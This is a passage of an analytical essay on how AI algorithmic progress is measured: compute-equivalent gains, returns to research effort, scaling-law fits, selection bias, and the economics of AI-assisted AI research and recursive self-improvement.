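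*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier attempt to measure such improvements on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. Its reference system is the unimproved model.

The estimates came from published results rather than new experiments, and those results often gave only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on some tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so Toolformer's gain was estimated as equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute.

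| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per answer, relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that splits up a task and learns from its mistakes | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 |
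| InstructGPT, trained on human examples and preferences | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other language tests | about 0.3% | 1 |

Most of the improvements studied raised test performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and the extra training usually took less than 1% of the original compute. But the gains are often narrow. A calculator helps with arithmetic, while more training compute tends to help with almost everything, so a gain of 20 on one test does not make a model as useful as one trained with 20 times the compute. Some improvements also use much more compute per answer, which this measure leaves out. Comparing models from different developers adds further error, because GPT-3 and Toolformer differed in more than their tools.

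Davidson and colleagues counted compute but not human labour. This matters most for InstructGPT, which needed people to write examples and judge answers. Its gain of 3,900 for 0.3% more training compute makes the improvement look almost effortless, but a developer without those people could not have achieved it. Their method also would not work well for Astra's two scores, because 99.9% is so near the maximum that extra training could not raise the plain model's score much beyond it.

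### Measuring the work

A full adjustment for effort would require the hours each team spent on its system, which developers rarely publish. They often leave out even the number of tuning trials, which is much easier to record. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, and only 10% reported the number of trials. Brundage could count the people on AlphaGo's team, but not the hours they spent on hand-made features.

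Hours alone don't measure human effort well, because an expert may find good settings in an afternoon that a beginner would miss in a month. One way to account for skill is to measure the compute needed to replace it. Dodge's team used random search to tune BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a text. They needed 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics chip, before the expected best score matched the one its developers had published. They suspect that the developers had combined intuition with a lot of tuning, neither of which the original paper reported. The 18 days are a rough estimate of the compute needed to replace that unreported work, and searching a wider or narrower range of settings would give a different estimate.

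Developers also reuse work. For a popular model, years of experience have narrowed the range of settings worth trying, so ten trials achieve more than they would with an unfamiliar design. Dodge's team doubts that any simple method can make such comparisons fair, but points out that the budgets need no adjustment if a model with little tuning beats one with a lot, because more tuning would only increase its lead. If the heavily tuned model wins, either the model or the tuning could be responsible.

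Automatic tuning replaces human effort with compute. Melis and colleagues used about 1,500 training runs to tune one LSTM. They estimated that trying every combination of five values for each of its six settings would have taken nearly 8,000 runs, though the correct figure is 15,625 (5⁶). An analyst who counted only the human effort, or only the compute of the final run, would miss nearly all the work of tuning. To compare a hand-tuned system with an automatically tuned one, the analyst has to count the compute of the whole search.

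The same can now happen with tooling and built-in knowledge. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness that let it run its own code, the model wrote tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' movements. Brundage would have counted these programs as human input specific to the game if a person had written them, but they belong under test-time compute because the model wrote them during the test.

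### When work on one task produces a general method

Adjusting for effort can undervalue research, because people often discover general methods while working on a single task. For example, several techniques Wu developed for KataGo are not specific to Go, and AlphaZero's general algorithm grew out of years of work on Go. An analyst who marked down the early Go programs for the labour behind them would judge them correctly as isolated results, but might underestimate what the field gained from them.

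Researchers can test whether a method is general by applying it to a new task without further adjustment. Melis and colleagues tuned a one-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters on the Penn Treebank, then trained it on Wikitext-2 with the same settings. Its perplexity on Wikitext-2 was 76.3, better than the 87.7 of the best earlier LSTM of similar size. Tuning it again on Wikitext-2 reduced the perplexity to 65.9. In this case, a little over half of the total improvement came from methods and settings that worked on both datasets, and the rest required new tuning for the second one.

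## Research effort behind a field's progress

Compute, data and human work on a single system directly affect its score, so an analyst can ask what the score would have been with less of each. Research effort produces the algorithms themselves, so removing its whole effect from a milestone would also remove all algorithmic progress.

Dividing a field's algorithmic progress by its research effort is more useful than subtracting the effort. The result, called research productivity, helps show whether progress would continue at the same pace if effort stopped growing. Brundage argued in 2015 that AI forecasters should assess the scale and quality of this effort, but he did not say how to relate it to progress.

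### The idea-production equation

Economists relate the two with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for whole economies:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the efficiency of a field's methods. In AI it is often the inverse of the training compute needed for a given performance, so A doubles when that compute halves.
- L is research effort, for example the number of researchers. (In earlier sections L stood for a model's loss.)
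- θ is a constant that depends on the units.
- λ describes how much faster progress becomes when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as methods improve. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers keeps A growing at a constant rate. If it is above 0, the number has to rise.

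Suppose that in a hypothetical field λ and β are both 1, and 100 researchers are initially enough to double efficiency every year.

| Year | Researchers | Efficiency | Doublings a year per 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 400 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 800 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 16 | 0.0625 |

A graph of efficiency would show steady progress, although each researcher's productivity halves every year. If the headcount stayed at 1,600 from year 4, efficiency would rise by 69%, 41% and 29% in the following three years. Another field might have made the same progress with 100 researchers throughout, because its β is 0. The two fields would have identical milestones, but only the first would slow down without more hiring.

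For A and L both to grow at steady rates, the effect of extra researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty. This means that λ × g_L = β × g_A, where g_L and g_A are the two growth rates, and therefore

r = λ / β = g_A / g_L

Economists call r the returns to research effort. In the long run, doubling a field's research effort makes it 2^r times as efficient as it would otherwise be. In the first invented field, r is 1.

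### Chips and the American economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, compares progress in several technologies with the research effort behind it. Chip makers kept doubling the density of transistors about every two years, but by the end of the period studied, this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A forecaster who looked only at chip density would have missed this decline in research productivity.

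Bloom's team found a similar pattern across the whole American economy. They measured A by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital do not explain. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27, close to the team's own estimate of 0.32.

But that estimate assumes that research effort drove productivity, which the data barely support. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted λ and β to the same figures in *Estimating Idea Production*. Effort and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating the two exponents separately. They could not rule out a λ of 0, which would mean that research effort had no effect (p = 0.13). There may be good reasons to believe that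 research matters, but they have to come from outside these data. Other critics had already argued that the result for chips depends on which research is counted.

### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues had better data for the chess engine Stockfish. They calculated its efficiency from the Elo ratings of successive versions and measured effort by the number of tests its developers completed each day on Fishtest, a shared testing platform. They estimated λ at 0.39, so doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by about 31%. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

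Dividing the growth rates, 55% a year for efficiency and 23% for tests, would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times as high. This shortcut works for steady growth, but Stockfish improved in jumps, including a large one in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. The evidence that testing affected progress was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but it could be misleading because developers may run more tests when they already have promising ideas. The tests also run on computers, so this measure of effort is closer to experimental compute than to hours of human work.

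For each of four other fields, the team had little more than a single overall rate of improvement. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject, and combined the data with broad initial assumptions about λ and β.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
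| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

SAT solvers have the highest estimated r, even though computer vision improved much faster. The team's growth rates imply that the number of authors rose by almost 90% a year in computer vision but only about 9% in SAT solving. However, the search for vision papers included only those that also concerned deep learning, a young subject that had started with few authors. A search of all computer vision papers would probably have shown slower growth in effort and so a higher r.

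Another weakness of the SAT estimate is that Erdil's team did not measure its two-year doubling time directly. They assumed that software had improved at the pace of Moore's law, based on the time-leap experiment by Fichte and colleagues. In that experiment, software's share of the gain depended heavily on the machine. The intervals in the table do not include errors of this kind, so the ranking of the four fields is not reliable.

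### A model of AI progress from compute and labour

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, modelled AI research as a whole with a formula that economists use for factories:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is the output of AI research, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people in relevant occupations, and A measures productivity. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to compute. If α is 0.20, a 10% increase in compute raises output by about 2%, and a 10% increase in labour raises it by about 8%.

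The value of 0.20 for α comes from pay in American research and development organisations, not from AI data. In a competitive market, the formula implies that labour receives a share 1 − α of the value it helps to produce, and in these organisations employees' pay makes up about 80% of that value. Computing power doubles about every two years, and with an α of 0.20 this alone would double output every ten years. Papers and patents on AI also doubled about every ten years over the full period.

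Results on AI tests improved much faster. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets, and both the index and the individual benchmarks doubled in roughly 2.5 to 3 years. They suggest that AI's share of all computing power, which they had assumed was constant, has grown. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

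Using one formula for both papers and benchmark scores also causes a problem. With constant compute and labour, the formula predicts a constant number of papers a year, which is reasonable. But it also predicts constant benchmark scores, which would mean that a field makes no progress unless it adds researchers or compute. The idea-production equation avoids this because effort determines how fast efficiency grows rather than its level.

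An α of 0.20 is probably too low for today's leading AI developers. One 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. By Douglas and Verstyuk's reasoning, α would then be closer to two thirds.

### Headcount, papers and spending

The estimates of r all depend on how analysts measure effort. Headcount is the simplest measure. Staff numbers at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but they include people who do no research. Analysts also have to decide how widely to count. For a chess engine, they could count only its own developers or everyone who studies game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows faster.

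Papers are easy to count, but they appear after the work is done, and companies keep some of their best methods secret. If developers publish less, effort can seem to fall while it is growing. New laws can change patent counts. Some studies, such as Douglas and Verstyuk's, use papers and patents to measure what research produces, so the same document could represent effort in one study and progress in another.

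Spending covers both people and equipment, but if developers compete for the same researchers, some of any increase only raises salaries. An analyst can correct for rising prices, though no standard price index suits AI research, where the price of compute falls quickly and wages do not.

Brundage suggested "quality-adjusted research years", a measure he took from Muehlhauser and Sinick, and noted that studies of clean energy had used funding as a substitute. Adjusting for quality makes sense, since a few exceptional researchers may contribute more than a large team. But he gave no procedure for it. Judging researchers by their discoveries would be circular, because research productivity compares discoveries with effort.

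### The compute that researchers use

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so counting only people leaves out much of the effort. OpenAI uses most of its research compute for work other than final training runs. Later estimates found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues, combines people and compute in one measure of research effort. The measure's growth is the average of the two inputs' growth, weighted by each input's share of spending. Weighting by spending assumes that developers divide their budgets efficiently, so that the last dollar spent on each input is equally productive.

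In an invented example, a laboratory spends a third of its research budget on researchers, whose number doubles every year, and two thirds on experiments, for which compute grows 3.3-fold. Its research effort then grows by

2^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3) = 2.8-fold a year

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, r is about 1.1. An analyst who counted only the researchers would calculate an r of 1.6 and credit human ingenuity for a gain that came partly from more experiments.

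The weighted average does not show whether one input can replace the other. If every idea needs a large training run, doubling the number of researchers will mostly lengthen the queue for the same machines. The extra people will help much more if researchers can compensate for scarce compute by choosing better experiments. Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative cost of labour and compute to test whether one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive.

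Laboratories could settle the question by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. Cunningham's team suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### AI's share of the research

AI systems now do some of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale that Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic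 calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

By Anthropic's own ratings, more than 90% of its work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured was at AL5. These ratings describe who does the work, not how much faster research goes. If Claude's 26% took no time and nothing else changed, a project would finish 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be lower because people still spend time supervising that work, or higher because Claude also helps with most of the rest.

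Direct estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Such surveys are weak evidence because, as METR's research has shown, people find it hard to judge these effects accurately. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

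The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but research output did not necessarily grow in proportion. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Cunningham's team asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without further growth in human labour or training compute. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, which makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Their condition for this loop to sustain an acceleration is

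r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figure of 6.5 comes from past models and means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham's team set r to 1 because they estimated that efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year. Each point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%.

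The team estimated the actual increase in productivity at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, as Anthropic's staff reported, it rose by about 9% with each point, because 4^(1/16) is 1.09. The team concluded that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

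Other published estimates could change the conclusion. One from February 2026 puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the team's estimate of 9%. But the 9% assumes a fourfold gain over 16 points, which the team acknowledges is probably too high. A twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. In a July note on the paper, METR (2026) called the calibration "very loose" and said the effect of AI capabilities on algorithmic progress was the model's most uncertain relationship.

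### Human hours as a unit

When AI does part of the research, an hour of human work no longer represents a fixed amount of effort. Suppose the headcount in the invented field stays at 1,600 after year 4, but better AI tools double each researcher's effective effort every year. Efficiency would keep doubling, and progress per researcher would stop falling. β would still be 1, and each doubling of efficiency would still take twice as much effort as the last, but an analyst who counted only people might conclude that ideas had stopped getting harder to find.

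The analyst could add the compute that runs the AI researchers as another input, as Cunningham's team do, but the team found no data on how much of developers' research budgets goes to it. That share may be changing very quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

AI work is also difficult to convert into equivalent human hours because the rate depends on the task. Recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging. Epoch AI has divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one. An analyst could use this list to convert the work task by task, but would still need to measure how many human hours AI saves on each.

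## Estimating all the inputs together

Nobody can rerun ten years of AI research as an experiment, holding one input constant while changing another, so researchers who want to explain a whole field's progress collect records of many past systems, fit one equation to them, and estimate how much each input contributed. Economists had already developed this approach for national economies.

### Growth accounting

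Growth accounting divides an economy's growth between capital, labour and a remainder:

g_A = g_Y − s × g_K − (1 − s) × g_L

Here g_Y, g_K and g_L are the yearly growth rates of output, capital and labour, and s is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The remainder, g_A, is the growth of total factor productivity, which Bloom's team used to measure progress across the American economy.

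Suppose output grows by 4% a year, capital by 5% and labour by 1%, and s is 0.3. Capital accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.7, which leaves 1.8 for productivity. This residual includes better technology, but also everything the analyst failed to measure.

Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued in *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967) that the residual shrinks when economists measure the inputs better. A count of hours worked, for instance, leaves out improvements in workers' skills. If workers in the invented economy also became more skilled, so that effective labour grew by 2% a year, labour would account for 1.4 points of growth and productivity for only 1.1. Total growth would be the same, but the residual would be more than a third smaller.

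Algorithmic progress is usually estimated as a residual too, so the same argument applies. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiment, newer data contributed more than newer recipes, which suggests that this residual would shrink considerably if analysts could measure the quality of training data.

Economists can take the weight s from what firms pay for capital and labour. AI researchers have no market price that shows how much a tenfold increase in training text reduces a model's loss, so they have to estimate the weights and the residual from the same records.

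### An equation for language models

Ho and colleagues did this for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from Hoffmann's formula for the loss and added two factors, q_N and q_D, for improvements in efficiency:

L = E + A / (N q_N)^α + B / (D q_D)^β

- L is the model's loss on a test text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. (In the formula for performance, E stood for human work.)
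- A / (N q_N)^α is the additional loss because the model has only N parameters.
- B / (D q_D)^β is the additional loss because it trained on only D tokens.
- α and β determine how quickly these two losses fall as the model and its training set grow. A and B set their size.
- q_N and q_D measure how efficiently a model uses its parameters and data. If q_D is 2, the model learns as much from its training text as a model from the reference year would from twice as much.

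Both factors grow at a constant rate with publication date, so q_D = exp(b × (Y − Y₀)), where Y is the publication date, Y₀ is the reference year and b is the rate.

Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so gains in parameter efficiency and data efficiency multiply. If the parameters needed for a given loss halve every 24 months and the tokens every 12, the compute needed halves every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

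To fit the equation, the team collected results for over 400 models from about 200 papers and some tests of their own. They had the necessary figures for 231 of the models. The tests used Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. The team kept at most three models from each paper so that no research group's work would count too heavily.

They tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each one predicted a model left out of the fit. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in these predictions. Most versions set E to zero, because the records did not contain enough information to estimate it.

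The paper's main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The uncertainty around this estimate differs between versions of the paper.

| Version and method | Halving time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred equation | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) |
| Preprint, ten best equations | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) |
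| NeurIPS conference version, preferred equation | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) |
| NeurIPS conference version, many equations combined | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 (95%) |

The preprint's abstract gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The NeurIPS version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months in its abstract, but describes almost the same range as a 95% interval in its main text.

If the compute needed halves every eight months, it falls 2.8-fold a year. As yearly rates, the preprint's interval is 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, and the later one is 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates, but a forecaster who quotes "about threefold a year" with the narrower interval makes the result look much more certain than it is.

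The 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach's team tried to explain comes from extending this trend from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in their records. They estimated that training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. The two factors multiply to 22 billion, and compute accounts for 58% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

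### Dividing credit between inputs

Percentages on a logarithmic scale describe growth in the inputs, which is not the same as their effect on the score. When inputs reinforce each other, an analyst who changes one at a time gets a different answer depending on the order. Suppose four combinations of algorithm and compute give these scores:

| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 40 | 55 |
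| New algorithm | 45 | 75 |

The total gain is 35 points. Changing the algorithm first adds 5 points, and compute then adds 30. Changing compute first adds 15 points, and the algorithm then adds 20. The Shapley value, from game theory, is an input's average contribution over every possible order. The algorithm gets (5 + 20) / 2 = 12.5 points and compute gets (30 + 15) / 2 = 22.5, which add up to 35. With three inputs, there are six orders to average.

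In the SAT experiment, software's share of the improvement was 30% on the old machine and 80% on the new one. Its Shapley share is the average of the two, 55%. This is a convenient way to divide the credit, but a forecaster still has to decide which comparison is relevant. In the invented example, the new algorithm is worth 5 points if compute stays at the old level and 20 points at the new level, so the average of 12.5 points is wrong in both cases.

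Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values in their study of image classifiers. They fitted an equation for accuracy on ImageNet:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C and D are scores for effective compute and effective data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns each into a number between 0 and 1. Since the two are multiplied, plentiful compute cannot fully make up for poor data, or the reverse. The fitted score for compute is

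C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

with compute measured relative to AlexNet's. A year of algorithmic progress raised C by 0.159, slightly more than multiplying compute by e (2.7) would. After repeatedly resampling their data to measure the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They found no clear sign that algorithms had come to use data more efficiently.

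Epoch AI summarises the Shapley results as roughly 45% of progress from compute, 45% from algorithms and 10% from data. The shares vary a lot between pairs of systems, as they do in the language study.

| Systems compared | Algorithms | Compute or model size | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| Images: AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| Images: ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |
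| Text: recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 44% | 17% | 40% |
| Text: recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 24% | 50% | 26% |
| Text: LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 18% | 83% | 0% |
| Text: Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 5% | 57% | 38% |

Algorithms generally account for a smaller share of progress in later comparisons. Ho and colleagues found no sign that algorithms improved more slowly after the Transformer appeared, so they think the main reason is that developers increased compute faster.

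The row for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers shows a weakness in the method. This was the largest change of design in the period, yet algorithms get only 18% of the credit. The equation includes a network's publication date but not its design, so it would give an LSTM and a Transformer published on the same day the same efficiency. The 18% is therefore what two years of average progress would contribute.

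Ho and colleagues also fitted a version of their model with a separate term for Transformers. They estimated that Transformers gave a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), which is about 23% of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* let the gain grow with compute and attributed 72% of the progress it measured to the switch to Transformers.

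### When every input rises with the calendar

Algorithms, model sizes and training sets all improved or grew over the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate. In an invented field, every developer's training set grows 2.7-fold a year, so that its natural logarithm rises by 1. The logarithm of the loss falls by 0.10 a year. If model size does not matter and E is zero, the equation requires only that

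β × 1 + γ = 0.10

where β is the effect of data and γ the effect of a year of better algorithms. The yearly gain in data efficiency is exp(γ / β).

| Effect of data (β) | Effect of a year (γ) | Yearly gain in data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.3-fold |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.7-fold |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 55-fold |

All three rows fit the records perfectly, and more records of the same kind would not help the analyst choose between them. The analyst can separate the two effects only by using models that depart from the trend, such as one trained on an unusually small dataset in a late year.

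Real records contain some models like that, but apparently not enough. Erdil and Besiroglu found that quite different values for their equation's constants could fit almost equally well. They had to add prior assumptions because, without them, the estimated effect of data was unrealistic in about 5% of resampled datasets. When Ho and colleagues left out the Transformers, which were almost half of their models, the 90% interval for the halving time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months. A negative halving time means that algorithms became less efficient.

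In their published fit, Ho and colleagues attributed nearly all algorithmic progress to better use of data and almost none to better use of parameters. Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, later wrote in Epoch AI's essay on software progress that small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse this result. The estimate of total progress changed much less.

The records also provide little evidence about whether gains depend on scale. Versions of the equation that let α and β change over time or differ between designs predicted the left-out models about as well as the preferred version. A good fit is therefore not evidence that every developer would have gained the same factor at every level of compute.

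### What the equations leave out

Neither equation has a term for human work. If researchers spent more time tuning their models each year, or became more skilled at preparing them for the tests, the resulting improvement would appear in q_N and q_D as better algorithms. Ho and colleagues note that researchers may have adopted more favourable ways of running the tests over time, such as dividing the text into tokens differently, but think the measured gains are too large for this to explain.

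Data quality is also missing. The team acknowledges that q_D combines better data with better use of data, and that the equation cannot separate them.

An analyst following Jorgenson and Griliches would try to measure these inputs and add them to the equation. But tuning and data quality probably also improved over time, so each new term would make the effects harder to separate. The analyst would also need records that developers rarely publish. Research effort needs no separate term because it affects the loss through the algorithms that q measures.

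### Whitfill's selection bias

The equation assumes all developers have equally good algorithms on any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this is unrealistic and can bias the result in either direction. Developers can learn how good their algorithms are from small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use. Their choice of inputs then depends on the quality of their algorithms, which is not in the records.

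If developers with better algorithms also tend to have larger training sets, perhaps because skilled teams are good at both, their low losses come partly from the algorithms and partly from the data. The fit attributes both effects to the data, so it overestimates the effect of data and therefore underestimates algorithmic progress.

The opposite can happen if good algorithms reduce the need for large training sets. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic has better algorithms than xAI and can build the leading model with a modest amount of data, so it has no reason to collect more. Models trained on little data then do surprisingly well, so data appear to matter little and the fit overestimates how much progress comes with the passage of time.

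To show the size of the error, Whitfill considers training data alone and sets E to zero. Let ε be the amount by which a developer's efficiency, on a logarithmic scale, differs from the average for that date. With many records, the fitted effect of data is

β_fitted = β × (1 + Cov(ln D, ε) / V)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if developers with better algorithms use more data and negative if they use less. V is the variance of ln D that remains after removing its trend over time. When training set size closely follows this trend, V is small, and even a weak relationship between algorithms and data can cause a large error. The estimated effect of time moves in the opposite direction to β_fitted, which makes the error in the rate of progress even larger.

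Whitfill then ran a simulation with the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' records. He set the true rate of progress in data efficiency at 45% a year, gave each developer a random advantage or disadvantage, and fitted the equation to the simulated losses. He repeated this 1,000 times for each degree of correlation between algorithms and data.

| Correlation between ln D and ε | True yearly progress | Estimated yearly progress |
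|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 16.5% |
| −0.5 | 45% | 93% |

The errors depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, and Whitfill cautions against taking their exact sizes seriously. But the simulation shows that the same records could yield a rate far below or far above the true one.

Whitfill also offers tentative evidence that the estimated rate of progress is too high. In experiments that varied the amount of data but kept the algorithm fixed, β was about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Since the rate of progress is the effect of time divided by β, a β that is nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Correcting it would lengthen an eight-month halving time to six years. He calls this a first-pass estimate, because the studies could differ for many other reasons. The exponent in Hoffmann's published formula is 0.28, which would give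 a factor of seven instead of nine.

One likely reason is that most of Ho and colleagues' equations leave out E, the loss no model can remove. According to Hoffmann's formula, a model with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens has a loss of 2.19, of which only 0.34 comes from limited data. Adding 1% more data therefore reduces the total loss by only about 0.04%, even though β is 0.28. An equation without E needs a much smaller exponent to fit this. Its estimate of the effect of time is also smaller, so the ratio between the exponent and the effect of time may hardly change. This is consistent with Ho and colleagues' finding that including E made little difference to the halving time.

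The factor of nine is therefore weak evidence that they overestimated progress. But Whitfill's general objection is still strong, and Anson Ho accepts that it could be devastating to his own paper.

Whitfill suggests two remedies. Researchers could assign compute or algorithms at random in experiments, or find an event that changed how much compute developers had without affecting their algorithms. A sudden shortage of chips might qualify, but only if it did not lead developers to look for more efficient methods.

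### Compute's effect within a model family

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with part of the problem by estimating the effect of compute separately. It first places 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how sharply scores rise with capability. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models.

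The next equation relates capability to training compute F:

C_m = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k is the effect of compute, and b is the quality of the algorithm. The Rosetta Stone team estimated k within three families of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Each family has four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, so compute varied while algorithms and data stayed the same. This avoids having to separate the effects of compute and time across the whole set of records.

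The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 a year (exp(0.297 / 0.168)). But small differences in k greatly change this figure.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
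| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The team could not explain the low slope in the LLaMA 3.1 family and had no strong reason to leave it out, so the overall range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year. When they followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9-fold.

The method also assumes that k, measured on a few Meta models, applies to every other developer at every scale. If newer algorithms make better use of extra compute, k should rise over time, and the calculation would attribute that change to b. The team lacked the data to test this.

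### MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher asks how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The work is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an Artificial Analysis index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, he found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He drew a line through these records and calculated the yearly fall in compute.

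The median across levels was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by how much he trusted each level was about 60-fold. The individual results ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. After considering other evidence, he expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Fitting a line through so few points can produce absurd rates. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating this difference between two companies' compute choices as a month of progress implies that the compute needed for the same performance falls fivefold every month, or by a factor of 5¹² (about 244 million) in a year.

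Following only the records also favours models with underestimated compute. Suppose a capability always takes the same amount of compute, and estimates typically miss by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest of ten estimates will be about a third of the true figure on average. As developers release more models, the record keeps falling even though the algorithms have not improved.

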